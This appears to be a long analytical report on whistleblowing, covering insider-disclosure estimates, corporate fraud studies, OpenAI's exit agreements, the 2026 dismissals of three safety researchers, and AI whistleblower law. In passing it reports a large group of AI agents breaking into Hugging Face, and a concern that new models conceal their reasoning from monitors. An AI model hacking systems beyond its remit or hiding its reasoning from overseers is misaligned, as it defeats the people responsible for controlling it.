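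The larger problem is that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Suppose that 100 firms each have 1,000 insiders and a secret, and that ten of the secrets come out within six years. The true p is about 0.0018 percent. A researcher who sees only the ten exposed cases, and assumes as Grimes did that exposure had a 50 percent chance, would estimate p at about 0.012 percent, more than six times too high. Grimes acknowledges this bias but thinks his generous head counts outweigh it. They may, but nobody can check, because the size of the bias depends on how many secrets are still hidden.

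A single p is also unlikely to fit every secret. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", that insiders are likely to defect when doing so would do them little harm and bring them a large reward. An engineer with a young family and unvested shares, asked to keep quiet about a remote danger, is in a very different position from Snowden.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

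Volkswagen's engineers hid a large fraud from regulators for years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in about 2006 and realised that it could not meet stricter emissions standards. They wrote software that detected official tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. Staff at IAV, an engineering contractor, helped to design and test it, according to the department's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

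Some Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers about the software that cheated emissions tests, but none is known to have told a regulator before outsiders noticed that the cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University reported this in 2014, and regulators then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. In August 2015, when the regulators were already close to the answer, an employee told Californian officials about the software, against the instructions of supervisors in Germany. The company admitted the cheating in September.

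Volkswagen already had an ombudsman's office where staff could raise concerns (Anchorage Daily News, 2015). But an engineer may have had good reason to distrust the internal routes. The people American prosecutors later indicted included two from quality management and product safety, where an engineer might expect to report a concern.

Volkswagen staff remained reluctant to talk even after the emissions scandal broke. In November 2015 the company promised not to dismiss employees who came forward by the end of the month, although it might move them to other duties, according to BBC News' *Volkswagen sets emissions scandal amnesty deadline*. Siemens had made a similar offer during a bribery scandal, and about forty whistleblowers came forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VW offers some employees amnesty for information on cheating* (2015). Many of them had presumably known something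 for a while. If so, fear of dismissal had been lowering the chance that someone would report, and management's promise raised it within a month.

How much we can learn about p from the silence of Volkswagen's staff depends on how many people knew, and nobody has published a reliable count. If 50 people knew for nine years, a p of 0.07 percent gives a 73 percent chance that all of them stay silent, so their silence needs no special explanation. Even a p ten times higher would leave a 4 percent chance. If 500 people knew, a p of 0.07 percent would also give only a 4 percent chance of silence, and we would have to conclude that Volkswagen's staff were unusually unwilling to talk. Commentators cite the case because nobody spoke, so it is also a biased choice, in the opposite direction from Grimes's.

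### Who exposes corporate fraud?

A fairer test starts with cases chosen without regard to who exposed them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against domestic firms with at least $750 million in assets, and removed weak cases, such as those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for under $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it.

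Someone outside the firm's management and board exposed 152 of the frauds. Dyck and colleagues credit employees with 17 percent of these, or about 26 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, account for 14.5 percent, the media and industry regulators for 13 percent each, auditors for about 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, for 7 percent. Employees expose more frauds because they come across the evidence on the job, whereas a short seller has to search for it. Their true share may be higher, since a news story based on an employee's secret tip would count as a media detection.

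Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds that came to light, but the chance that they will expose a given fraud is lower if some frauds stay hidden. If one fraud stayed hidden for every one that came to light, employees would have exposed only 8 or 9 percent of the total. At most of the firms that were caught, some employees must have known and kept quiet until someone else found out.

Employees report physical dangers much more often. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, obtained all of the more than one million tips filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. Tips trigger about 22 percent of OSHA's inspections. Someone who reports an unguarded machine is often protecting himself, has a rule to cite and knows whom to call. We can't estimate p from these tips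 without a count of the dangers that nobody reported.

Tips from insiders may also make enforcement more effective. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) found that penalties were higher and executives' prison sentences longer when a whistleblower was involved. This may be because insiders supply better evidence, or because the worst frauds attract more whistleblowers.

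### Do rewards bring more people forward?

Under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, someone who sues on the government's behalf can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Such suits are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in healthcare and 14 percent of those in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for some features of the industries, but healthcare may differ in ways they could not measure.

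*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to an experiment. It used more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits from 1994 to 2012, a period in which three appeals court rulings raised what whistleblowers could expect to gain. Each ruling bound only the courts in its own region, so the study could compare the change in those courts with the change elsewhere over the same years.

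Courts subject to the new rulings received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department investigated the suits for longer, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3 percent, which is evidence against critics' view that rewards attract worthless claims. Whistleblowers also did not become less likely to raise the matter inside the firm first.

If p rose by the same 6.9 percent, the chance of a disclosure would rise only from 50 to about 52 percent among 1,000 insiders, and from 3.4 to 3.6 percent among 50. But the rulings only increased an existing reward. Introducing a reward for the first time might have a much larger effect, as the healthcare figures suggest.

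### Does the fear of disclosure change what firms do?

The discussion so far concerns detection, the chance that wrongdoing comes to light once it has happened. Fear of detection may also deter managers from wrongdoing, and even a small chance of exposure can do so if the loss would be large. Volkswagen, for example, agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. At a p of 0.07 percent, 50 insiders over nine years have a 27 percent chance of producing a disclosure, so the expected loss would have been more than $1.1 billion. The people who approved the software presumably never made this calculation, or thought their colleagues were far less likely to talk.

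Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, identified 317 large listed companies whose employees had complained to OSHA between 2003 and 2010 of retaliation for whistleblowing, and compared them with similar firms that had no known complaint. The accused firms had fewer accounting irregularities and less aggressive tax practices for at least two years afterwards, according to Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*.

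POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct* points out that Wilde's sample leaves out whistleblowers who did not file a retaliation complaint. Part of the improvement might also have happened anyway. If complaints tend to come in a firm's worst years, the next years will usually look better.

The threat of being reported may deter fraud even at firms that no employee has yet accused. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Lee used the fact that American states passed their own False Claims Acts at different times between 1987 and 2010. A firm was exposed to a state's law if the state's pension fund owned its shares, because whistleblowers could then earn a reward for reporting fraud against the fund. Exposure reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. She found that the SEC's reward programme had a similar effect, according to Chicago Booth, the university's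 business school. Researchers can only count detected frauds, so if the laws also improved detection, the true fall in fraud was probably larger.

*The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2021) describes the first known leak from a tax haven bank. Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, copied customer files in 2002 and later sold some of them to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. The leak became public on 14 February 2008, when police raided the home of the head of Deutsche Post.

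In that quarter, foreign deposits in tax havens fell by more than 10 percent relative to deposits in other banking centres. Johannesen and Stolper also found that the share prices of 46 Swiss banks with links to tax evasion fell by 2.2 percent over four days, after allowing for market movements. The fall was 6.1 percent at the banks that American prosecutors later investigated. Share prices did not fall at Swiss banks without such links, so a general shock to Swiss banking is an unlikely explanation.

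Twelve later leaks had much weaker effects. The researchers think that tax evaders and their bankers learned from the first leak that a leak was possible, and learned little new from the later ones. A firm whose managers have never imagined an insider talking may therefore change its behaviour a great deal after the first disclosure in its industry. Later disclosures may expose particular wrongs without making other firms much more careful.

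### When the danger breaks no law

Much of what these studies measured depends on fraud being illegal. A False Claims Act reward is a share of what a court or settlement recovers, so someone who reveals a lawful danger gets no reward. Dyck and colleagues also thought that for many employees the main benefit of reporting a fraud was avoiding liability for it. An engineer working on a product that is dangerous but legal has no such liability to avoid. The depositors who fled Liechtenstein and Switzerland feared prosecution, but a firm whose conduct is lawful risks only its reputation and perhaps a new law.

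Danger is also harder to prove than fraud. An investigator can show that an invoice is false. But a researcher may think a new AI model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster while her colleagues honestly put it at 0.1 percent, and a journalist cannot tell from a leaked document who is right. The disagreement may also make her doubt herself enough to say nothing.

Other differences from fraud may make reporting more likely. People may care more about a risk to life than about misstated earnings, and staff and their families may share the danger themselves. Lawful conduct also sometimes becomes public. Google employees learned of Project Maven and told the press, and reporters found out about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. But those secrets were easy to understand, and many people knew them. The fraud studies give good reason to think that rewards and safe reporting channels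 raise p, but they offer little help in estimating p for a technical danger that no law forbids.

### Insiders and international AI agreements

An international agreement to limit AI development would turn some of these dangers into violations. Its members would need ways to check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model, and several proposals rely partly on insiders. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) includes whistleblowers among ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, some built on chips and monitoring devices and others on personnel, including whistleblower programmes.

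Relying on whistleblowers assumes that enough people know about a violation, recognise it as one, and can safely reach someone who will act. Suppose a secret project needs 200 people who understand what it is. If each has a 0.07 percent chance of disclosing it in a given year, the chance of at least one disclosure that year is about 13 percent. Using Grimes's highest estimate of each person's chance, the result is 5 percent, and using his lowest, it is under 0.1 percent. For a 90 percent chance of disclosure within a year, each person's chance would have to be about 1.1 percent, more than 40 times Grimes's highest estimate.

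An agreement could raise p, the yearly chance that a given insider reports or leaks, by making the work plainly illegal, paying for information, and offering asylum to those who supply it. But if a government ran the project, an insider would risk prison or worse, and her family might be within the government's reach. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly expanded its own programme. Its main organisation, Biopreparat, employed about 30,000 people at its peak, according to its former deputy director, Ken Alibek. The first senior scientist to reveal Biopreparat to the West, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about fifteen years after it was founded. Even if only a tenth of the staff understood its real purpose, Grimes's method would give a p of about 0.0015 percent.

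Insiders look more useful when combined with other methods. If satellites, inspections and chip records together had a 70 percent chance of catching a violation in a year, an independent 13 percent chance of a disclosure would raise the total to about 74 percent. An insider might also tell inspectors which building to visit, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

Exposure also becomes more likely the longer a project runs. Over five years, the project with 200 people would have an even chance of exposure at a p of 0.07 percent. But if AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know the secret, and they may not have to keep it as long. At the same p, a team of 30 that finished in six months would face about a 1 percent chance that one of them talked.

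## What does speaking out cost, and whom does the law protect?

Whether an insider discloses a danger depends partly on what she would lose. In their study of American corporate fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales also recorded what happened to employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names. In 82 percent of cases, the employee said the firm had fired her, forced her out or significantly changed her duties. The figure relies on the employees' own accounts, and whistleblowers who quietly kept their jobs may have been less likely to make the news. Employees at an AI company can lose much more than their salaries, because they hold so much of their wealth in the firm's shares.

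### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested shares, which they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its share sales, which were almost the only way to turn the shares into cash because the company was private.

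Suppose an engineer left OpenAI with $2 million in vested shares. Ordinarily she would keep them, but under OpenAI's terms she would lose them unless she signed the agreement, so keeping her freedom to criticise the company would have cost her $2 million.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said openly that he had given up equity so he could criticise the company in future.

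Vox reported the terms on 17 May. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless it had made the same promise to them.

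The threat to cancel shares worked on people who signed, even if Altman was right that OpenAI never carried it out. The ban on mentioning the agreement made the threat more effective, because outsiders who heard no criticism from former staff couldn't know that a contract might explain the silence. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, credit press coverage for OpenAI's reversal and think the law did little for Kokotajlo.

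### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked frontier AI companies to make four commitments:

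- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets; and
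- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. By then, the company had dropped the contract terms that the first demand covered. The fourth demand was much harder to accept because it would let employees judge when the other routes had failed. The signers accepted, however, that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. A company that made these commitments could still drop them later, as Google did with its weapons pledge.

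### Shares, visas and silence

Owning shares in a firm can make disclosure expensive for an employee, even without a gagging clause. If an engineer holds $3 million in shares and news of a danger would cut the firm's value by a tenth, telling a reporter costs her $300,000 even if nobody identifies her.

In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal looked for evidence that firms use this effect. They studied share options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed now and are worth little if the share price falls. Firms that misreported their finances granted more options to ordinary staff while misreporting than comparable firms did, and more than they granted in other years. Among the misreporting firms, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

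We would expect this pattern if managers were buying silence, but it does not prove that they meant to. A firm that inflates its profits may also be trying to look like a fast-growing company, and fast-growing companies grant options generously. The motive makes little difference to the employee's incentives. AI companies grant shares mainly to recruit and keep people, but those shares still give employees a reason to keep quiet.

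Many software engineers have less to fall back on than a frontier AI researcher. David Widder and co-authors surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21 for *It's About Power* (2023). Participants' concerns ranged from particular bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and advertising. Money, immigration status or their organisation's incentives often limited what they could do. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns.

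People who volunteer for a study of ethical concerns presumably have more of them than most, so the sample cannot show how common these obstacles are. It still helps explain why McNamara and colleagues found that showing developers a code of ethics changed so little. Widder's participants had already identified a problem, and a list of principles would not have removed obstacles such as depending on an employer for a visa. Widder and colleagues recommend helping engineers build collective power as well as teaching them to spot ethical issues.

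### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In July 2026 a large group of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, investigate the attack. Korbak was the technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to help analyse the records.

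Korbak and Balesni were also campaigning to keep AI reasoning readable. Many current models write out their intermediate steps in words, called a chain of thought, so people can check what the model is doing. A model that did more of this reasoning without writing it out might be more capable but harder to monitor. By August, Balesni and colleagues had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful while revealing less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the report's source.

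Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that security staff then asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete themselves. A week later, according to the same report, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

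Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees. They write that they acted within OpenAI's "working norms of the time", and that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while Korbak worked on it. They say Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. They deny being the source for The Information, and say the article damaged their effort to get companies to agree on limits.

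Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He said that communicating with METR was his job, and he believed OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents.

In Wang's case, OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it to the executive within minutes.

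OpenAI apparently does not dispute some of the underlying events, but it disputes the rest of this account. In a 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It said it did not fire them for raising safety concerns, which it encourages, and that it has never fired anyone for doing so. It also said it agreed that the industry should keep its models monitorable.

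The company later told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself, but did not explain what Wang had done wrong.

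### What outsiders can and cannot establish

Both sides agree that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt and that Wang had access to an inbox that was not hers. They disagree about whether OpenAI's rules allowed what the researchers did, and about why it dismissed them. OpenAI has not published the policies or the findings of its investigation, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. The self-deleting messages, which might have helped or hurt the researchers' case, are presumably gone.

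The most useful missing evidence is how OpenAI treated colleagues who did the same things but had not criticised the company. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, many other employees probably used them, and an employer that enforces a rule only against its critics is retaliating even if the critics broke the rule. But 394 OpenAI employees, by the researchers' count, signed the July letter calling for a slower pace of AI development, and there are no reports that the company dismissed many of them, so most people evidently did not lose their jobs for public criticism alone.

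The company may also have been sincere and wrong. A firm that is looking for a leak and finds two employees deleting their conversations with its suspect could draw the wrong conclusion, and nobody can check the deleted messages to correct it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything. Balesni later wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation" by people who were short of sleep after a hard summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but those commentators had not seen the evidence.

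The effect on colleagues does not depend on who is right. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. No survey has measured how widespread this fear is, and Korbak is more likely to hear from sympathisers. But the company gave its staff no way to tell what was allowed, and cautious employees who cannot tell will avoid some things that are. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without admitting that it had dismissed anyone unfairly.

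On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

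The lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer by 13 November, and it is unclear whether it did. They could not compel a reply because their party was then in the minority. Democrats won both chambers that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so from January they will chair the committees that can demand documents. An inquiry by one of those committees could establish much of what outsiders now have to guess.

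Earlier cases at OpenAI are just as hard to judge. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

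### What the law covers

A court could order a company to produce evidence in disputes like these, but only if some law gives the employee a claim. Suppose an engineer helping to train a very large AI model comes to believe that the training run could produce a system that escapes its developers' control. No law forbids the run, but she tells a government agency about it, and her employer dismisses her. Whether she has a claim depends largely on where she works and what her job is.

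| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | A civil suit, with temporary court orders and legal fees |
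| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The firm or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Depends on national law; the employer must justify the dismissal |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |
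| US securities law, including SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone with information | A possible breach of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Penalties on firms that obstruct reports; reinstatement and double back pay for retaliation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill pending in Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, poor security, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and certain managers | Reinstatement and double back pay |

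California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, so it would not help our engineer. SB 53, the state's 2025 statute on frontier models, also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", which roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as a model evading its developer's control.

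SB 53 therefore covers the danger she fears, but it may not protect her, because it protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who spots the problem while fixing the training software might have no protection, although a colleague on the safety team could report the same fact and be protected. She must also choose the right office. The statute lists the attorney general and federal authorities, but not the state's emergency services office, which collects firms' incident reports under the same law.

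The list of recipients also matters for the OpenAI dismissals. METR is a private organisation, so SB 53 would not protect a conversation with its staff merely because it concerned a danger. Warnings that the three researchers gave to their own managers could count, if they worked in California and the danger met the definition. They would have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal. If they did, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. No court has yet applied the statute to facts like these.

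SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to update the person who reported. This meets part of the second demand in the "Right to Warn" letter. Reports go to the firm's own officers and directors, but the letter's signers also wanted them to reach regulators and independent experts.

**New York.** Our engineer would do better under New York's general labour law, although it was not written with AI in mind. It covers all employees, and since 2022 it has protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. The law makes some exceptions, such as when she reasonably believes that serious danger is imminent or that her supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

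Her main difficulty would be the word "specific", which appears in the same phrase in the law that protects federal civil servants. In a case brought by Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. A danger that could do harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify. An engineer who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent, some time after the run ends, has a strong case on seriousness but a much weaker one on likelihood and timing. Courts in New York need not follow that ruling, but a company's lawyers would quote it.

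New York's RAISE Act, a statute on frontier AI models, takes effect in January 2027. It mainly sets duties for firms, but it may help employees by making some dangers legal violations, which are easier to report.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects the engineer if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, even if she turns out to be wrong. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

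On a strict reading she does not meet the test, because a lawful training run is not a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks that come from development itself. If she thinks her firm has skipped that work, she can report a suspected breach. The firm's broad duty thus protects much of the reporting that a separate right to report dangers protects elsewhere. The directive takes effect through member states' national laws, however, so an engineer employed in San Francisco would struggle to use it against an American employer, even one that sells the model in Europe.

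The directive also does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, because Britain has left the EU. British law protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. But when workers report to someone outside the firm, their protection depends heavily on whom they tell, and Britain has no single AI regulator to receive such reports.

SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from obstructing a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies as well as listed ones. In July 2024, unnamed whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI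 said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that staff of listed companies may also have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law passed after large accounting scandals, if they report fraud on shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. More AI staff can use the law now that Anthropic has listed its shares. A dangerous training run may become a securities matter if the firm tells investors that it has the danger under control when its managers know otherwise. To use the law, an engineer would have to present a warning about public safety as a complaint about what the firm told its shareholders.

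### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that the development, deployment or use of AI may pose to public safety. The research organisation LawAI regards this protection as the bill's most important feature, because it would cover people who cannot point to any breach of the law.

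Our engineer would qualify if she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that the firm had not dealt with it properly. The bill is much broader than SB 53 because it would cover her whatever her job title. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, points out that she would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove a breach. She would still face the argument over what "specific" means. Like SB 53, the bill would protect reports to officials and managers but not directly protect a conversation with an outside evaluator or a journalist.

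AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, welcomes the bill because it would also stop employers from using arbitration clauses to hide disclosures. The group wants Congress to strengthen the bill. Unlike the EU directive, for example, the bill does not cover job applicants.

A dismissed employee could win back her job and double her lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). This remedy is less generous than it looks. If she loses L in wages and has a probability q of winning, she can expect to recover 2qL. That matches what she lost only if

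2qL ≥ L, so q ≥ ½

An employee with $800,000 in lost wages and a 40 percent chance of winning would expect to recover $640,000. She would wait years for the money, and a court might not compensate her for unvested shares that rose in value in the meantime. The bill offers no reward to offset these losses (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Its main value may be to make managers hesitate before they dismiss someone.

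The bill has supporters in both parties, and 22 groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in its favour, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending in November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one does not pass by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

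Congress could also weaken staff's existing protections by passing a federal AI law that overrides state AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, is being redrafted to override only state laws that are less strict. California's protections would have a better chance of surviving under that version.

### Trade secrets and security

AI companies make a serious case that disclosure can itself do harm. A description of how a firm builds its best model is very valuable to rivals and foreign governments. Weeks before the October dismissals, police arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to the Free Press Journal. Anthropic gave METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, but told its employees not to share model architectures with them because it thought the risk of leaks was too high. People who fear a race between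 AI companies have particular reason to worry about leaks, since a leaked design may help a less careful developer catch up.

The argument applies mainly to leaks, because a reporter publishes what she learns and the firm cannot control a chat on a personal phone. The dispute over Signal is about this lack of control. Disappearing messages protect secrets from anyone who later steals the phone, as Korbak says, but they also prevent the employer from checking which secrets went out. The argument is weaker against confidential reports to government agencies, which already handle drug formulas and weapons designs. Agencies do suffer leaks and break-ins, so some risk remains. But if a company will not trust any public authority with evidence of danger, the public has to rely on the company alone.

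An engineer can often describe a danger without explaining how the technology works. She can say, for example, that a test failed or that managers cancelled one. This is harder when the danger comes from the design itself. Korbak and Balesni feared architectures that would hide a model's reasoning, and the architecture is what OpenAI most wanted to keep secret. Nobody could have warned an outsider that a company was adopting such a design without revealing something valuable about the design.

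The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like older employment law, this whistleblower exception does not cover an engineer who discloses details of a training run she believes is lawful. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports, which should help safety staff in California. An engineer outside that group could have a strong claim under New York's law over her dismissal and still face a lawsuit over the documents she took to the regulator.

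## What have scientists done when they believed they were in a race?

Legal protection helps only people who want to object. Some keep quiet because they believe they are in a race, and that if their own side slows down, a rival will get there first and do it worse. Leaders of AI companies make this claim today, but scientists acted on it long before. People involved in two secret weapons programmes, one missile defence programme and one voluntary pause in genetics left first-hand accounts of what they believed about their rivals and what they did about it.

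### Rotblat and the German bomb

Fear of Germany brought many scientists into the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, began experiments in 1939 to test whether a bomb was feasible. He reasoned that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate (quoted in Miller, 2005, *leaving manhatten project*). He never meant the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany.

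Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, early in 1944. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said he realised on arrival that his fear of a German bomb was groundless. He reasoned that if the Americans needed such an enormous effort with their industry intact, Germany could hardly manage it under bombardment. That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the remark as a disagreeable shock, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day fighting Germany. Rotblat admits he could not recall Groves's exact words.

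Rotblat still stayed for most of the year, and asked to leave only towards the end of 1944, when it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Security officers then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the agents had invented conversations, although he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

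Because Rotblat kept his real reasons for leaving secret, his colleagues thought he was going home for family reasons. His resignation ended his own part in the work, but the secrecy kept it from making the people who stayed think about why they were staying.

### Why almost everyone else stayed
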